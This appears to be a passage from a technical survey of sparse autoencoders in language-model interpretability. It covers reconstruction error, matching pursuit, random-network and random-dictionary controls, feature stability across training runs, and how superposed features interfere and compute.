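Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

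z = σ(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns an activation with d coordinates into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero. Each number in z is a latent. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent by its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. These directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and the vectors b to minimise the average of

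‖x − x̂‖² + S(z),

where S is a penalty on active latents. In the basic version σ is the ReLU and S is proportional to the sum of the latents, which also shrinks the coefficients. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, σ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, and S is proportional to how many latents are still active.

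Allowing more active latents reduces the residual only slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals for 14 sets of activations from language and vision models, each with a dictionary of 8,192 directions. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the residual by 10 to 31 per cent.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Matching pursuit, the greedy variant of the procedure behind the weak structure theorem, can replace a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder this way in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, with unit-length directions D₁, D₂, …. It starts with r = x − b, where b is a learned bias. At each step it finds the direction D_j with the largest product c = D_j·r, adds c to the latent z_j and subtracts c·D_j from r. As in the energy-decrement lemma, this lowers the energy of r by c². If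 the procedure ran forever, r would converge to the part of x − b that no combination of the directions can produce. When there are more directions than dimensions, they usually span the whole space, which makes this part zero.

An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents in one pass, which causes errors when directions overlap. In the earlier example, the unit vectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are 60 degrees apart. If x = v₁, an encoder that takes the dot product of x with each vector and keeps both latents gets coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Its reconstruction is (1.25, 0.43), which misses x by 0.5. Matching pursuit subtracts v₁ first, which leaves a residual of zero. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), found that on four vision models the matching pursuit autoencoder explained more of the variance than ordinary ones with similar sparsity. Its reconstruction always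 improved with more steps, whereas a TopK autoencoder trained with one value of k could get worse when run with a larger k.

### Differences from the structure theorem

Tao's procedure stops when no element of S correlates with the remainder by more than ε. The autoencoder of Costa and colleagues stops after a fixed number of steps. The version in Chanin's 2025 post *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* stops when the remainder is small enough or when it selects the same latent repeatedly. Neither rule checks that the remaining correlations are weak. Costa and colleagues' autoencoder chooses the largest product, not the largest absolute value, so a strong negative correlation can remain. The encoder in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses the absolute value, as the proof does.

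The theorem also takes S as given, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations it has to reconstruct. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary directly out of activations, repeatedly adding those that matching pursuit approximates worst with the current dictionary. This took about 1 per cent of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder, though reconstruction was generally somewhat worse.

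Finally, the theorem limits the number of pieces in one object, while an autoencoder limits the number of active latents for each input. Sixty latents may be enough for every token, but the sixty differ from token to token, and a description of the whole dataset may need all 16,384. "Pseudorandom" can therefore mean either that r has a small product with every direction in the dictionary, for a single input, or that no simple function of the input predicts r across the dataset. Even noise never meets the first condition perfectly. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest product between a random unit vector and any of them is typically about 0.08.

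The loss doesn't penalize either kind of correlation. But for a fixed set of latents, fitting an ordinary decoder is a linear regression, so if the decoder directions can have any length, the best decoder leaves a remainder r that is uncorrelated, across the dataset, with every latent. The same reasoning applied to the last layer of a classifier. However, the activation x is not a linear function of the latents, so x may still predict r.

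### Why a smaller remainder can be worse

An autoencoder with a learned dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations whose features they had chosen. The activations had 768 dimensions and were built from 16,384 feature directions, with about 34 features active at a time. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit autoencoders left the smallest remainders but were poor at recovering the directions and at detecting when a feature was active. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also have to reconstruct each activation from only the first part of their list of latents, were the best at both tasks but left comparatively large remainders.

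Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more, and most autoencoders explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more by fitting accidental overlaps between directions, but its latents matched the true features less well.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports nearly the opposite. On a small hierarchy of concepts, matching pursuit recovered every direction when related concepts overlapped little, and the other autoencoders did not. But that test had 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, so it involved no superposition. The larger test is closer to what researchers expect in a language model, and evidence from language models agrees with it. According to *Shaped SAEs* (2026), matching pursuit improves reconstruction in language models but has not made latents better at detecting known concepts.

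Newer dictionaries continue to reduce reconstruction error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lowered it for 47 of 51 existing autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160m, at about the same sparsity. Lower error does not necessarily mean that the latents are closer to the network's own features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* finds similar reconstruction scores for trained and untrained networks, and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that reconstruction can stabilize before the dictionary does.

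### Comparing the error with random perturbations

In early 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether the remainder behaves like noise in GPT-2 small. For 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream with their reconstructions and measured the change in the next-token probabilities by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Gurnee then replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the original. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points, so the effect of the error depends on more than its size.

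Reconstructions are usually a little shorter than the original activations, but this did not cause the gap, because shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. Errors accumulating over many tokens did not cause it either, since the gap remained when Gurnee replaced a single activation. The size of the gap varied widely. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, and some were far more harmful.

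Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) replied that the random points were too mild a baseline. Gurnee's perturbations were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations vary in only 250 of 1,000 dimensions and the later layers ignore the other 750. Then only a quarter of a random perturbation's energy affects the output, compared with all of the reconstruction error's. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the energy, so the reconstruction would look about four times as harmful for this reason alone.

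Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of artificial activations with the same means and covariances as real ones and used their difference as the perturbation direction. In a second baseline, they used the difference between two real activations. An earlier baseline had subtracted the activation being tested, which they showed does unusual damage. With the new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the reconstructions. It was nearly the same in layer 6 but still differed considerably in other layers.

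This explains much of Gurnee's result but doesn't show that the remainder is harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some with negative signs. Deleting the remainder is therefore about as harmful as adding a random mixture of features of the same length. Both studies also compared deleting the remainder with adding something unrelated to x. Neither study ran a test modeled on causal scrubbing, which would keep the reconstruction and add the remainder from a different input.

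The reconstruction doesn't fully account for the structure either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary directions, matching some statistics of real latents. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, where small perturbations hardly change the output. The artificial activations had no such plateaus, so how latents occur together probably matters too.

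### What a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues asked whether the activation x predicts the remainder r. They collected about 247,000 activations from the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted a linear map from x to r on 150,000, and tested it on the rest. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of r, depending on the autoencoder. A linear function of x also predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length of r.

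Some of this is unavoidable because r is part of x. Suppose the remainder holds 20 per cent of the variance in every direction and is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. The best linear map then multiplies x by 0.2. Its prediction explains 20 per cent of the remainder's variance and always points in the same direction as x. But Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the prediction and x, so the map does more than rescale x. They conclude that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

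Features missing from the dictionary would explain this. Larger dictionaries should then leave less for the linear map to predict, and they do. Engels and colleagues call the part of r that the map cannot predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, this error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. In other layers it shrank a little. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

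Engels and colleagues compared the two parts by training a new sparse autoencoder on each, using an original autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B in which the parts were about equally large. The new autoencoders left 54 per cent of the linear part and 59 per cent of the nonlinear part unexplained. Latents from the nonlinear part were also slightly harder to interpret. The difference between the parts is small, and even the nonlinear part is far from pure noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that a sparse code with perpendicular directions captures only a small share of noise spread evenly over many dimensions. For example, the 60 largest coordinates of a random vector in 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, hold about 13 per cent of its energy. The new autoencoder captured 41 per cent of the nonlinear part. The comparison is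 rough, because noise concentrated in fewer dimensions is easier to capture.

Nonlinear error may come largely from the autoencoder rather than the network. Engels and colleagues model r as the sum of three parts: features missing from the dictionary, a dense component of the activation that no sparse code can represent, and mistakes in the coefficients and directions of the learned features. They suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of these mistakes. When they added known amounts of noise to artificial reconstructions, their estimate of the nonlinear part had a correlation of 0.90 with the true amount. But they had built the artificial data from a real dictionary, and the method failed on sums of random vectors, so separating the parts depends on assumptions about what activations are like.

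A better encoder did not help much. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and chose the latents with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, and nonlinear error hardly changed. This is evidence against the suggestion in *From Flat to Hierarchical* that step-by-step encoding can recover features that ordinary encoders miss, although that paper trained the dictionary along with the encoder. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) instead searches the remainder for new directions and adds a direction as a new latent only if no existing latent can capture it. This applies the energy-decrement idea to the dictionary itself. Tao similarly suggests letting the set of structures change between steps.

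### Dense signals

A sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to signals that are always present, because each active latent adds to the penalty or takes up one of the k places for active latents. Trained autoencoders nevertheless contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these are artefacts of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the dense signals come from the network.

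Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents track the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph. Others lie largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of the possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed some of these directions, the entropy of the predictions changed, meaning the probabilities became more or less evenly spread. The effect shrank considerably when they froze the step that rescales the activation before the scores are computed, which suggests that the network uses these directions to adjust its confidence. These latents would look like noise in a test that measured only their direct effect on the scores.

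### Features that are not single directions

A dictionary of single directions is also poorly suited to features that need several dimensions. Engels and other colleagues had earlier found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, such as the one for the days of the week. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, moving three days ahead is a rotation. An autoencoder can give each day its own latent and reproduce all seven points exactly. The active latents then show which day it is, but not that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

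The remainder matters when a feature is continuous. Suppose a network represents the exact time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder has seven directions, each pointing to noon on one day. Only the latent for the current day is active. The remainder is zero at noon, grows to 0.43 at midnight, and averages about 6 per cent of the activation's energy. The best linear map from the activation predicts only about 6 per cent of the remainder's variance, so almost all of the remainder is nonlinear error. Yet it follows a simple rule, because together with the active latent it gives the time of day. To keep the error below 0.1 with one active latent, the dictionary would need 32 directions for a single two-dimensional feature.

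Nobody knows how much of the error in language models comes from this. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) links the curved shape of the set of activations at each layer to how fast the error at that layer falls as autoencoders grow. Engels and colleagues also mention a small recurrent network, trained by other researchers, whose "onion-like" features do not lie in any linear subspace.

Some directions may change their meaning from text to text. Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite dense latents that seemed to mark which of two topics in a passage was current. Pushing the activation along one of these directions made the model continue with the corresponding topic. For the 11 most successful pairs, a language model judged the continuations by comparing them with example texts. The result was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 per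 cent when they came from other passages. A dictionary that gives each direction one fixed meaning would misdescribe such a pair even if it reconstructed the activation perfectly.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers who trace a model's computation step by step have to account for the part of the activation that their features fail to reconstruct. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. They replaced all such layers of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder whose features can contribute to several layers. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Errors can build up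 across layers because errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each layer's output, the error, back as a fixed vector. This makes the model's output exactly match the original's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because the errors are different for every input. Each error appears as an error node in the attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what the errors influence but not what produced them. Yet Engels and colleagues' linear predictions show that such errors can depend strongly on the activation. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses error nodes in the same way for image generators.

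*ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction errors by building its graphs from the network's own neurons. However, it has to group these neurons before describing them. It also drops neurons whose influence is below a threshold, so its graphs still leave out part of the network's computation.

### Whether the remainder is pseudorandom

The remainder of a sparse autoencoder is not pseudorandom with respect to linear functions of the activation, which are about the simplest class of tests. Adding the linear map's prediction of the remainder to the reconstruction fixes this. The nonlinear error that is left passes every linear test almost by construction, like the product of two bits, which no weighted sum of the bits could predict.

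A counting lemma for linear tests would then imply that deleting the nonlinear error hardly changes the network's output. In Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues replaced activations with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the remainder, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore matters to the later layers about as much, for its size, as the linear part does, and passing linear tests is not enough to justify ignoring it.

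## Whether the extracted features reflect what the network learned

Deleting the part of a network's activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can discard part of a real mechanism. The opposite error is to credit the network with a feature that comes from the text alone or from the autoencoder. Sparse directions that people can name are easy to find, so finding them is weak evidence about what the network learned.

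### Why an untrained network looks interpretable

If all the weights of a transformer are random, each token still has its own random vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers. A latent that responds only to the vector for a rare word, such as "trainers", is sparse, and anyone who looks at examples of its activity will see the pattern at once.

Let an activation be x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a sparse autoencoder can still find z. Heap and colleagues make this argument in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and suggest that random nonlinear layers may also add sparsity. When they passed sparse toy data and Gaussian noise through a small random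 network, autoencoders could reconstruct both outputs with almost equal sparsity. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in transformers.

A test for learned structure needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like without that structure. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance. A second kept the trained token vectors and randomised the other weights in the same way. A third was the network before training. As a control, they also ran the trained network with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, which also destroys the structure of the text.

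For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents based on examples of their activity. It then used each description to predict whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar for trained and randomised networks. Regularities in the text are therefore enough to produce good scores on both measures.

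Earlier controls had given different results. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smaller Pythia models.

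Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity is spread across different tokens, separated the networks more clearly. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks and stayed low in the randomised ones. High entropy alone is not enough to show learning, since the control with fresh random vectors also had it. But only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the scores but do not conclude that autoencoders find no learned features.

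A fully random network is also an easy null model to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, recommends stricter comparisons as well, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. A feature that passes the comparison with a fully random network depends on training, but it might still come from a different part of the network than the one under study.

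### Random dictionaries

Another kind of control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and restricted them in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine when each latent is active.
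- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives averages over three runs with about 160 active latents per token. Concept detection is the accuracy of the best single latent at recognising a concept such as a profession or a programming language, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the experimenters try to change one fact about a word, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving the others unchanged.

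| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents scored 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that baselines like the soft-frozen decoder match fully trained autoencoders, and that current metrics cannot show that features are meaningful.

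The results support a weaker conclusion, because no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on concept detection but did badly at editing, where it scored 0.55. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it fails to make the intended change but leaves everything else intact. In layer 19 even the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.51, so the editing test was of little use for comparisons there. The paper's own significance tests, which covered two models and several autoencoder designs, favoured full training in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

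The soft-frozen decoder, which did match full training at editing, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. The best of the purely random directions reaches about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a component of 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 69 per cent and the editing score fell to 0.68.

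Even so, the gaps are smaller than expected if only a correct dictionary could score well. The editing test also trains a mask that selects which latents to change, so many imprecise latents together can have the same effect as one precise latent. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

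### Causal tests

Descriptions and concept detection both measure when a latent is active, not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information a network represents from information it uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what its role is.

How a latent varies with a behaviour can be a poor guide to how removing that latent changes the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing one latent. Predictions from the gradient of the output had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to how latents vary with the behaviour, had the right sign in only 17 to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

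Causal scores need controls too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold. The count was 328 for a trained autoencoder, 225 with a random decoder, and 3,040 with a random encoder, because nearly every latent was active with the random encoder. The autoencoders recovered none of the 50 known causal directions in a toy model. A large count therefore doesn't show that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

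### Training again with another seed

If a latent reflects something in the network, it should probably reappear when someone trains the autoencoder again from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such runs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared between autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160m, and 30 per cent between autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Over nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

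Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that appear in another.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent recurs across 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the comparison used only decoder directions. The dictionary was also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found less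 overlap in larger ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

Stability did separate trained from random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although descriptions of the latents could still score well. The loss of stability may be because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, too many for 16,384 latents, so each run on the random network may cover a different subset of them.

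In the trained network, the unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-token prediction. Their descriptions were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

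However, the unstable latents spanned a similar space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had no special arrangement and another 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but represented it with different directions each time, and a latent in it recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

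### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed.

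Other latents in larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. Training for sparsity therefore pushes an autoencoder with room for nine towards learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly.

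To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. With about four parts per latent, it explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Four directions chosen from an equally large set of random directions would explain only about 5 per cent, so the combinations are real, but they leave almost half of the variance unexplained.

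### Whether the split has to be unique

The structure theorem does not give a unique split either, as the example with two overlapping vectors showed. But any two valid splits give nearly the same count of three-term progressions, however different their pieces are, because the counting lemma ensures that the count for every valid structured part is close to the true one.

None of the autoencoder papers makes this comparison, but it helps explain their disagreement. Some uses of an autoencoder depend only on the sum of its active latents, so two dictionaries with nearly the same reconstructions are interchangeable for those uses. Other uses, such as labeling a latent, removing it or amplifying it to steer the model, depend on individual latents. A counting lemma for reconstructions would not justify these uses.

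*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) treats inconsistency between runs as a defect that researchers should fix. If latents change from run to run, others cannot reproduce a finding about one of them, and someone has to relabel the whole dictionary each time. To claim that a model has no feature of a certain kind, researchers would also need a complete list of its features, which no single run provides.

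Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. It assumes that each data point is exactly a weighted sum of at most k of the dictionary's d directions, and that two different choices of at most k nonzero weights never give the same vector. Under these conditions, some set of k·C(d, k)² examples is enough to determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from d.

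In a toy experiment with 16 directions, three active at a time, the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 examples. The TopK autoencoder needed only 50,000 to recover the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the required number exceeds 10³⁶⁰. The theorem also assumes no remainder. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), checking the condition on the dictionary is computationally intractable in general. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that it is poorly understood whether trained dictionaries satisfy such conditions.

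On a language model, Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents, which they consider high. They recommend TopK autoencoders, which were far more consistent than ReLU ones in their toy experiment. Two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite in language models. In GPT-2, with just over 60 active latents, 0.3 per cent of ReLU latents were unstable, compared with 10 per cent of TopK latents, but the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance (83 per cent, against 89 per cent for TopK). In the toy experiment, the TopK autoencoder was given the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. Nobody knows these numbers for a language model.

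Two training runs can also agree on the wrong features. Both could learn the nine coloured shapes when the network uses six separate features. They could also agree because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this is why another team found such good matches between adjacent layers. Their suspicion is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training.

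Others accept that the dictionary is not unique and choose one to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a stated set of questions about the network. Mathematicians take a similar approach when they judge whether a split into structure and randomness is good enough by what they intend to count. The paper also points out that a network can contain several mechanisms, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Several explanations may then be correct, and the remedy is to ask more specific questions.

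Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same across runs, even if it is not the individual latent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, that would be the plane, and a claim about the plane does not depend on how a particular run divides it. This works less well when the network uses particular directions within the plane, as it may if later layers respond to them separately. The network could use such directions even though unstable latents have little effect on the average loss. These latents are active on only about 0.18 per cent of tokens, so a behaviour that depends on one of them could change completely while the average loss hardly changed.

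## Interference between superposed features as noise

Features in superposition interfere with each other, so even someone who knew a network's true features could not read them exactly from an activation. Researchers often model this interference as random noise, which makes it simple to predict how many features a layer can hold. However, the overlaps between features in trained networks are not always random.

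### The size of random interference

The overlap (dot product) of two unit vectors that point in independent random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d, the square of the typical size. For d = 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

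Suppose an activation is the sum of the directions of k active features, each with strength 1. The reading of a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. For an inactive feature, this reading is a sum of k independent overlaps, each with variance 1/d, so its standard deviation is √(k/d). An active feature's reading is 1 plus almost the same amount of noise. With k = 50 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.11.

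If the network treats every reading above 0.5 as an active feature, an inactive feature causes a false alarm only when the noise exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, this happens about three times in a million, so a million inactive features produce about three false alarms per activation. The network misses one of the 50 active features in about one activation out of 8,000.

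The threshold removes almost all the noise. Without it, the squared readings of the million inactive features would add up to about 12,200, compared with about 50 for the active ones. Sparsity is just as important. With 500 active features instead of 50, the standard deviation rises to 0.35 and the number of false alarms to about 76,000.

As d grows, the noise falls slowly but the number of false alarms falls exponentially. The chance that one inactive feature exceeds the threshold is at most exp(−d/8k), so m features produce less than one false alarm on average if d is at least 8k·ln m. Doubling d to 8,192 would allow almost 40 billion features with the same three false alarms.

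In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of the readings when feature directions are drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an activation of a given length, the readings of inactive features are independent and normally distributed. But they all scale with that length, so an unusually long activation makes every reading noisier.

Li and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a network needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. Each pair has its own output unit, which adds the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold between 1 and 2. For a million features with 50 active, their large-network formulas give between about 9,300 and 14,200 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on how one counts errors. If one feature's reading is high by chance, it raises the sums for all pairs that contain that feature,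 so errors cluster. Most activations can then be free of errors even if the average number of errors is high. Treating the errors as independent would overestimate the dimension needed to make an error unlikely.

### Computing with superposed features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. With a million features, one output unit per pair would require about 500 billion units. The paper counts an AND as computed if some weighted sum of the neurons is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input with few active features. It requires this accuracy because if the sum were only higher when the AND is true, the gap could be too small for later layers to use.

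In one construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the input features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each of 1,000 features is connected to each neuron with probability 1/10. A neuron subtracts 1 from its number of active inputs and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of them are active. Any two features A and B have about 100 neurons in common, and the average output of those neurons estimates A AND B, so the same 10,000 neurons provide estimates for all 499,500 pairs. If only A and B are active, the average is exactly 1. If A and C are active but B is not, only the ten or so neurons that are also connected to C output 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0.

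For a fixed tolerance and a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of input features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer also represents every pairwise AND when its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution rather than designed. The AND of two features can be read by adding the activations of the neurons to which both features have weights of the same sign, subtracting the activations of the others, and rescaling. A linear probe can therefore find the AND of two concepts in an untrained layer, even if no later layer uses it. Because of this, Hänni and colleagues advise caution in judging how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders a network uses.

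In a deep network, small errors can grow from layer to layer until they turn a 0 into a 1. Two neurons per feature would make these errors easy to remove, because ReLU(2t − 0.5) − ReLU(2t − 1.5) turns every reading t below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. But in superposition there are fewer neurons than features, so each neuron has to help remove errors from many features at once.

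Hänni and colleagues construct a layer of d neurons that does this for up to about d^1.5 features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The layer works only if the errors are already small, so the network has to reduce them after every step of computation. A network of width about m^(2/3) that alternates the two kinds of layer can run a Boolean circuit with m features at each step and a very large number of steps. The result is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep few features active throughout.

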